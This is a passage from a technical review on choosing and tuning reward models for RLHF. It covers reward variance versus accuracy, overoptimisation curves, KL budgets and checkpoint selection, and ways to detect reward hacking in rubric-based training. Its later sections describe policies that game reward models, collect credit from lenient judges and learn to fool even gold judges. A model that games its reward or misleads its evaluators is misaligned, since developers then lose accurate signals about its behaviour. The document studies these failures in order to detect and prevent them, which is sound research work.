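The other benchmarks have thinner evidence. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They tested only four reward models, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Frick and colleagues trained language models with several reward models and had the public vote on the results. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark scores and the votes. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies. Tan and colleagues measured how accurately judges and reward models pick the right answer, but not how well they train a policy. For preferences that differ from person to person, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.37 between its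 own scores and PPO results, and lower correlations for two older datasets.

The contrast between best-of-n and PPO makes sense because accuracy measures only the order of the scores, while a policy update also depends on the gaps between them.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out how the gaps matter. Their central quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the responses that the policy actually writes to a prompt. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy gradient with the average score $\bar r$ as its baseline is $\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is limited by

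$$\|\nabla J\|\le \sigma_r\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The square root depends only on the policy. If the likely responses all score about the same, the gradient is therefore small, however correct their order.

Razin and colleagues show that a small gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected proxy or gold reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

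For example, suppose there are two reward models and a policy that writes responses A, B and C a third of the time each, and almost never writes D, which is gibberish.

| Response | Gold reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while Model 2 reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. Both use the full scale from 0 to 1, but Model 1 uses nearly all of it to separate gibberish from everything else. Model 1's scores have a standard deviation of 0.008 across the responses that the policy writes, compared with 0.31 for Model 2's.

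If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each response, the gold reward $g$ initially rises at the rate $\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)(g(y)-\bar g)$. This rate is 0.00067 for Model 1 and 0.02 for Model 2, so the gold reward initially rises 30 times as fast under Model 2, the less accurate model. A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under Model 1 writes A 40% of the time, while the best policy under Model 2 almost always writes A.

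Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version for these simplified policies. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and ranks the others wrongly. Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, since the same model may score one policy's responses far apart and another's close together. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would restore the size of Model 1's updates but magnify errors in the scores just as much.

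#### What they measured

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with the leave-one-out method, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five of the six proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed into a narrower range, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it a low variance. The table shows how each property correlated with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the data.

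| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gold reward gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models, and one of these, the squeezed model, was built to be accurate and slow. It did raise the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, training on some proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward itself, which had a lower variance than any of the five learned models. That advantage didn't last, because over long training the gold reward levels off sooner with a proxy and can decline.

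High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

#### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

The six-model experiment also shows that accuracy can be misleading when the test responses don't come from the policy. The proxy trained only on other models' responses was right on 76.2% of pairs written by other models but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The proxy trained only on the policy's responses scored 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A developer using a standard benchmark would have chosen the first proxy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with its profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The first proxy also had half the reward variance of the second, so the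 experiment can't separate the effect of low variance from that of low accuracy on the policy's responses. Both can be measured only on the policy's own samples.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) looked for the same gap in judges that write a verdict. They compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately.

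The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to label new pairs, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They trained the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. They then used each judge to train a policy through online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories per prompt and learns from the judge's choice.

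On a fixed set of 1,000 pairs, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the difference in peak Elo rating under the gold evaluator. The average gap was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
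|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The highest peak was 1736, from an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. With 14-billion-parameter judges and a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peaks were 1719 for answer-only and 1451 for reasoning. Reasoning led only with the smallest policy, by 1048 to 1013. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the comparisons between stories but not variation between training runs.

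The type of judge may not be the cause. The two kinds were trained differently, and the gold evaluator was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may favor the same outputs as the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies in two of the settings, it showed no clear preference, choosing the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line, and few readers would consider such repetitive stories good creative writing. The study covers only stories and pairwise judges, so it provides little evidence on whether a pointwise judge should reason before it grades.

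Comparing versions of one reasoning judge gives developers a more useful result. The version from 250 training steps agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of the fixed pairs and the version from 300 steps on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The type of judge and the training method were the same for both. It makes sense to save several versions of a judge during training and try others besides the most accurate one.

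### Forecasting the gain from the first step

Reflection found that the spread of scores before training predicts how much the reward will rise. Its forecast assumes that GRPO raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The expected reward $R$ then grows at a rate proportional to the average of reward times advantage:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[r\cdot\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_R}\right]=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

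Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. Without GRPO's division by $\sigma_R$, the rate would be proportional to the variance. For a pass-or-fail reward, $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 when half the responses pass and 0.1 when 1% do, so the reward starts rising five times as fast in the first case. Growth slows as $\sigma_R$ shrinks and stops at the pass@k ceiling, the result the starting model would get if we always picked the best of its $k$ attempts.

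Reflection fitted the constant on one run and forecast the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling alone. The spread at the start therefore provides a lot of information that the ceiling does not. However, the forecasts are of the training reward, which reward hacking also raises.

Noise in the scores also inflates the forecast. If real differences between responses and a judge's random errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured standard deviation is 0.14. Only the real differences can raise the expected reward, so the true rate is $0.1^2/0.14=0.07$ times the constant, half of what the equation predicts.

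The same approach works for a single behaviour, such as heavy formatting. If a fraction $\pi$ of responses show the behaviour, and those responses score $g$ within-group standard deviations above the others, the log-odds of the behaviour change at the rate $2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$. If $g$ is positive, training will spread the behaviour. Reflection measured $g$ on a few dozen groups before training, predicted which unwanted behaviours would grow, and changed the reward to suppress them.

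### A pilot before the main run

A developer can run all of these checks on one set of samples. A reasonable set has 16 responses from the starting policy to each of 400 prompts from the training set, so each candidate reward model has to score 6,400 responses.

The spread of a reward model's scores is their variance within each group of responses, averaged over the groups. For a judge, some of this variance is noise, which can be estimated by scoring some of the responses twice and taking half the average squared difference between the two scores. Subtracting the noise variance from the spread leaves the part the policy can learn from. If noise makes up most of the spread, averaging several evaluations should come before any training. A scalar model returns the same score every time, so its errors show up only in the accuracy check. Candidates with different scales can be compared after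 rescaling their scores to the same overall variance on a common set of varied responses.

It helps to count the groups in which all 16 responses have the same score, and to measure the share of tied pairs in the other groups. It also helps to use Reflection's $g$ to check whether longer or more heavily formatted responses score higher within groups.

**Accuracy on the policy's own samples.** This test draws one random pair from each group and has people, or a gold judge they have checked, choose the better response. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Accuracy well below the benchmark figures is normal; Razin and colleagues reported 59 to 66%. Accuracy should be higher on pairs with a large score gap, because those gaps cause the largest updates. Accuracy is also worth computing separately for pairs in which the worse response is longer.

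**A best-of-n curve.** Have the gold judge score all the responses. It should come from a different model family than the reward model, since related models may share the same blind spots. For each group of $N$ responses, sort them from the lowest to the highest proxy score and let $g_{(i)}$ be the gold score of the $i$-th. The expected gold score of the response that the reward model would pick from $n$ random ones is

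$$G(n)=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_{(i)}$$

Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 4, 6, 8 and 5. Then $G$ is 5.75 for one sample, 6.17 for two, 5.75 for three and 5 for four. The reward model helps when choosing between two samples, but the response it scores highest of the four is worse than average. A curve that turns down like this over many prompts is a reason to reject the reward model. Frick and colleagues saw this downturn in many reward models on programming problems. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the score of the best response in each set. The gap between that score and $G$ shows how much better the reward model's selections could be.

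A curve that keeps rising up to 16 samples is encouraging, but training can move the policy much further than selection does. If two candidates remain close, the next step is a short training run with each, though this can also mislead. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) compared six edits to a reward model and predicted how they would rank by gold reward over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.89. By step 200, late changes in gold reward had largely reversed the order on the paper's main measure, so stopping after 30 steps would have led to the wrong choice. For three real upgrades of the reward model, the early order held.

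## How far to optimise against an imperfect reward

A pilot tests a reward model only on responses that the starting policy already produces. Training then moves the policy towards responses the pilot never sampled, and at some point a higher proxy reward no longer means better responses. A developer therefore needs to know how far, in KL divergence, the policy can move from the reference policy before this happens with a given reward model.

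### Two curves for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022 by optimising policies against small proxies of a gold reward model. They used best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with PPO, and in most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. As optimisation went on, they recorded the gold reward and the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence.

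Best-of-n also creates a divergence, because selection changes how often each response appears. It depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.6 nats, best-of-16 has 1.8 and best-of-1,000 has 5.9.

Each method produced its own curve:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

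Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold reward. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means the improvement fades sooner. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Both have to be fitted separately for each method and proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then matched a new experiment that went up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right at the start of training, because its slope at $d=0$ is infinite.

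### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the gain peaks at 0.83 standard deviations when $d=1.67$, or 2.8 nats, which is roughly best-of-43. Best-of-16 already gains 0.80, while best-of-1,000 gains only 0.66. The gain returns to zero at about best-of-180,000.

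For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at 7.4 nats and the gain is 1.36. Because the coefficients are in an exponent, small errors in them move the peak a long way. If $\beta$ were 0.45 instead, the peak would be at 11.5 nats. Fitting the curve to the first part of a run is therefore a poor way to predict when the gold reward will start to fall.

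The same formula gives the gain lost by missing the peak. At $x$ times the peak distance, the policy keeps a fraction $x(1-\log x)$ of the peak gain, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Stopping at half the distance, or a quarter of the KL divergence, keeps 85% of the gain, while going to twice the distance keeps 61%, so stopping too early is better than stopping too late when the position of the peak is uncertain.

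A developer can't measure the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks under best-of-n and use it as the limit for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to reach the same gold reward, since a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

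### Why it falls, and what moves the peak

For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as responses become less like its training data, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. Random errors don't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed, the gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy, however far optimisation goes. With equal variances, that fraction is one half.

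In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward declined later in optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance, and four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons worked less well than one pass over 8,000 different ones.

Larger judges also helped in two recent studies. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges that answer without reasoning. Its Elo rating peaked at 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used pointwise judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that graded without reasoning, larger ones generally delayed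 the decline and raised the peak, but every policy had overoptimised badly by the end of training.

The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one had less to gain. With reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues saw a 4-billion-parameter policy peak near step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one near step 130. The first study measured divergence and the second counted training steps, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a run length that suits a small policy may be too long for a larger one. Divergence budgets don't transfer reliably between sizes either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model with an objective that had no reference policy. At similar divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter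 model showed severe overoptimisation, while the smaller and larger ones showed no immediate collapse.

### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but it may not make the policy any better at a given divergence. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and plotted gold reward against divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on that curve, much as stopping early would. At equal divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

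Liu and colleagues found much the same in 2026 when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge. The policy overoptimised at every penalty weight they tried, from 0 to 0.1.

The strongest evidence against the view that a penalty only imitates early stopping comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They stopped all their runs early, and a tuned penalty still raised the win rate against reference responses from 21.7% to 27.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 44.2% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter one. They searched for the best penalty strength in each case, so some of the gain may come from having more runs to choose from.

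They also tried resetting the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the best policy after $i$ resets is the same as with a single fixed penalty of weight $\beta/i$. But resetting gave a 1-billion-parameter summarisation policy a higher gold reward at the same divergence than any fixed weight they tried. Its win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, although a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family gained nothing (82.5% and 82.0%). The curve of gold reward against divergence therefore depends partly on how the policy reaches a given divergence, and a developer who has only tried fixed penalties may not have found the best curve.

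A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty weight in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. Even with the weakest penalty, the rating peaked at a divergence of only about 0.9 nats, so the stronger penalties had probably stopped the policy while it was still improving. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made reward hacking rarer than in the base model. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the base model, which undid this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

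### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO does not query a reward model during training, but it still overoptimises. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, it peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

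Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall but don't establish which formula is right, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the fitted curve.

The decline happens because the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to the responses in the pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that chooses A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that chooses each 1% of the time and chooses C, which no annotator has seen, the other 98% of the time.

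### How much the comparisons can support

None of these experiments yielded a formula for how the right amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a divergence budget of $K$ nats. The gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

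$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof gives one limit for the budget and another for the data. For the budget, a standard inequality relates the average of a quantity under one distribution to its average under another and the divergence between them. Applied to the gold reward, it gives, for any $t>0$,

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why gold reward at first rises in proportion to $d$.

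$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about responses that were never compared, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the highest of about $2pM$ normally distributed rewards, and the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

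Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives the developer a full ranking. A policy that draws a random subset of the suitable responses and returns the highest-ranked one gains nearly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when both terms in the minimum are large. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 1.4. The same scaling holds when annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking the better response.

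When the amount of data limits the gain, adding more raises it very slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, doubles its logarithm and so raises the gain by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, or 1.4. With $p=1$, doubling the number of comparisons from 100,000 raises the gain by about 3%.

#### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each one reached.

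For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit also held for the larger proxies, for noisy labels that reversed a third of the preferences, and for a calculation that reweighted the samples as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. Across all ten settings, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

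A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root. The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the measured gain needn't grow by a factor of exactly 1.4 when the number of comparisons is squared. Larger datasets contained more prompts as well as more pairs, so the result doesn't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts.

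### Setting a budget and choosing a checkpoint

Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. However, nobody knows $p$. With $M=100,000$ comparisons, the formula gives 11.5 nats if $p=1$ and 6.9 if $p=0.01$. When $p=0.01$, the construction that achieves the gain stops improving at 1.5 nats.

The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that has worked before, because $p$ then drops out. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 extra nats of divergence, and ten times as many justifies about 2.3. The more cautious bound gives half as much. Under both, a much larger dataset supports only slightly more optimisation. The formula also assumes that the policy uses its divergence efficiently. Reinforcement learning doesn't, so its gold score may peak at a higher divergence, and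 only gold scores from the run itself can show where.

The budget is for divergence per response, so a developer has to sum the log-ratios of the token probabilities over each response. Per-token averages can mislead, since 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats for a 500-token response and 10 nats for a 1,000-token one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that this sum works as a penalty when subtracted from the reward, but has an expected gradient of zero when placed directly in the loss.

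It makes sense to save checkpoints evenly spaced in $d$, for example at divergences of 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats, and score each one with the gold evaluation on the same held-out prompts. In the 2022 experiments, divergence without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at equal intervals of training would also be about evenly spaced in $d$. One run with a weak penalty then traces most of the curve. If compute remains, a few stronger penalties and a run with reference resets are worth trying.

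Gold scores are noisy, and the curve is flat near its peak. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each checkpoint writes one response to each of 400 prompts, the difference between two checkpoints' mean scores has a margin of error of up to 0.14. A sensible choice is the earliest checkpoint whose mean score is within that margin of the best. The choice should then be checked on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

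*EvalStop* (2026) describes stopping a run after $k$ consecutive declines in the held-out score and keeping the best saved checkpoint. If $k$ is small, noise alone can end the run. If the true quality were constant and the scores were independent noise, any three scores in a row would show two declines one time in six, and four would show three declines one time in 24. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, training to the end lowered Elo from its peak by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

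If the peak comes too early to be useful, a larger budget won't help, but collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses might. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. In the example with a peak at 7.4 nats, four rounds would raise the gain at that distance from 1.36 to 3.24. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up to $d$.

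A budget chosen this way applies to one combination of policy, reward model, prompts and training method, so changing any of them means measuring again. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by selecting and reweighting samples, without training a policy or using human preferences. The gold evaluation must also stay accurate as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained long enough against reasoning judges learned to get undeservedly high scores from the gold judge as well. When this happens, the gold score keeps rising and can't be used to decide when to stop.

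## Detecting reward hacking during a run

A falling gold score shows that a run has gone wrong, but not why. When the reward comes from a rubric, the judge may be giving credit for criteria that the responses don't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. A more accurate judge helps only with the first problem, so a developer needs to know which one a run has. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, separates the two by changing one part of the evaluation at a time.

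### Separating judge error from rubric omission

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from the RubricHub collection, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses for evaluation only.

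Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's responses. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it was too generous more often than too strict. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

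This design allows two comparisons. If the panel scores a response lower than the training judge did using the same rubric, the difference comes from the training judge. If the panel's models prefer one response with the rubric and another without it, the difference comes from the rubric.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts with both the training judge and the panel. A rising reward can mix real improvement with credit for things the policy hasn't done, so they looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

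$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

Suppose the training judge credits five criteria, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and had already credited the one with weight 5 at the previous checkpoint. The other four are new credits, with a total weight of 12. All three panel members reject the criteria with weights 4 and 2, two of the three reject one of the criteria with weight 3, and all three accept the other. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 6/12, or 50%. If a majority were enough, it would be 9/12, or 75%.

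With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed the same rise of about 25 points.

The high rates at the first checkpoint could come from judge errors and chance rather than hacking. The starting policy earned only about a quarter of the available medical credit from the panel, so if a judge wrongly credits 10% of all criteria, a large share of its credits are wrong. The policy also writes new responses at each checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit by chance. A developer can measure this background rate by sampling the starting policy twice and computing the rate between the two sets of responses.

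The rate can also rise because real improvement has slowed, so that fewer of the new credits are deserved. It is therefore best read alongside the panel's own reward. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level.

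### Three kinds of judge error

To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three kinds. The table uses invented responses to illustrate all three with one criterion from the medical rubrics. The criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (a lower concentration of red cells).

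| Kind of error | Share of errors | Response that wrongly earns the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass," with no mention of hemodilution |
| The judge infers something the response didn't state | 34.6% | "Pregnancy causes hemodilution," with no mention of plasma or red cells |
| The response covers the topic but not the specific point | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in several ways" |

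The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Some of this similarity may come from the classification, since GPT-5.4 was instructed to ignore the subject matter and describe only the logical form of each mistake. A developer can easily test for these errors by taking responses that meet a criterion, removing one required part from each, and counting how often the judge still gives credit.

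### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate treats a unanimous rejection by the panel as correct. But the panel members' F1 scores against human experts were about 0.8, no better than the strong training judge's, so some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge's F1 scores were 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. The rise in its exploitation rate is harder to explain by panel mistakes, because the panel stayed the same throughout.

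Three votes also carry less information than they seem to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

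$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which gives 3/2.12, or 1.4, for these three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5% of the items. Neither study tested rubric criteria, so the exact figures may not carry over. But if the panel shares a blind spot with the training judge, the exploitation rate will miss it.

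A policy can learn to fool judges that weren't used in its training. One of the policies that fooled the gold judge used by Liu and colleagues also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. Anyone reading a few of the winning responses would have noticed the problem, so people should regularly read the highest-scoring responses, regardless of the panel's scores.

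### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

The panel grades a whole rubric in one call, so checking 300 responses takes 900 calls to frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge and measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds these responses with the rubric and without it:

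$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric, $y$ is a response written with the rubric in view, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The gap is normally negative, because a response written to fit the rubric is less likely without it. Suppose a response's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it. The gap is −0.25, so a typical token is 78% as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.15, the figure rises to 86%.

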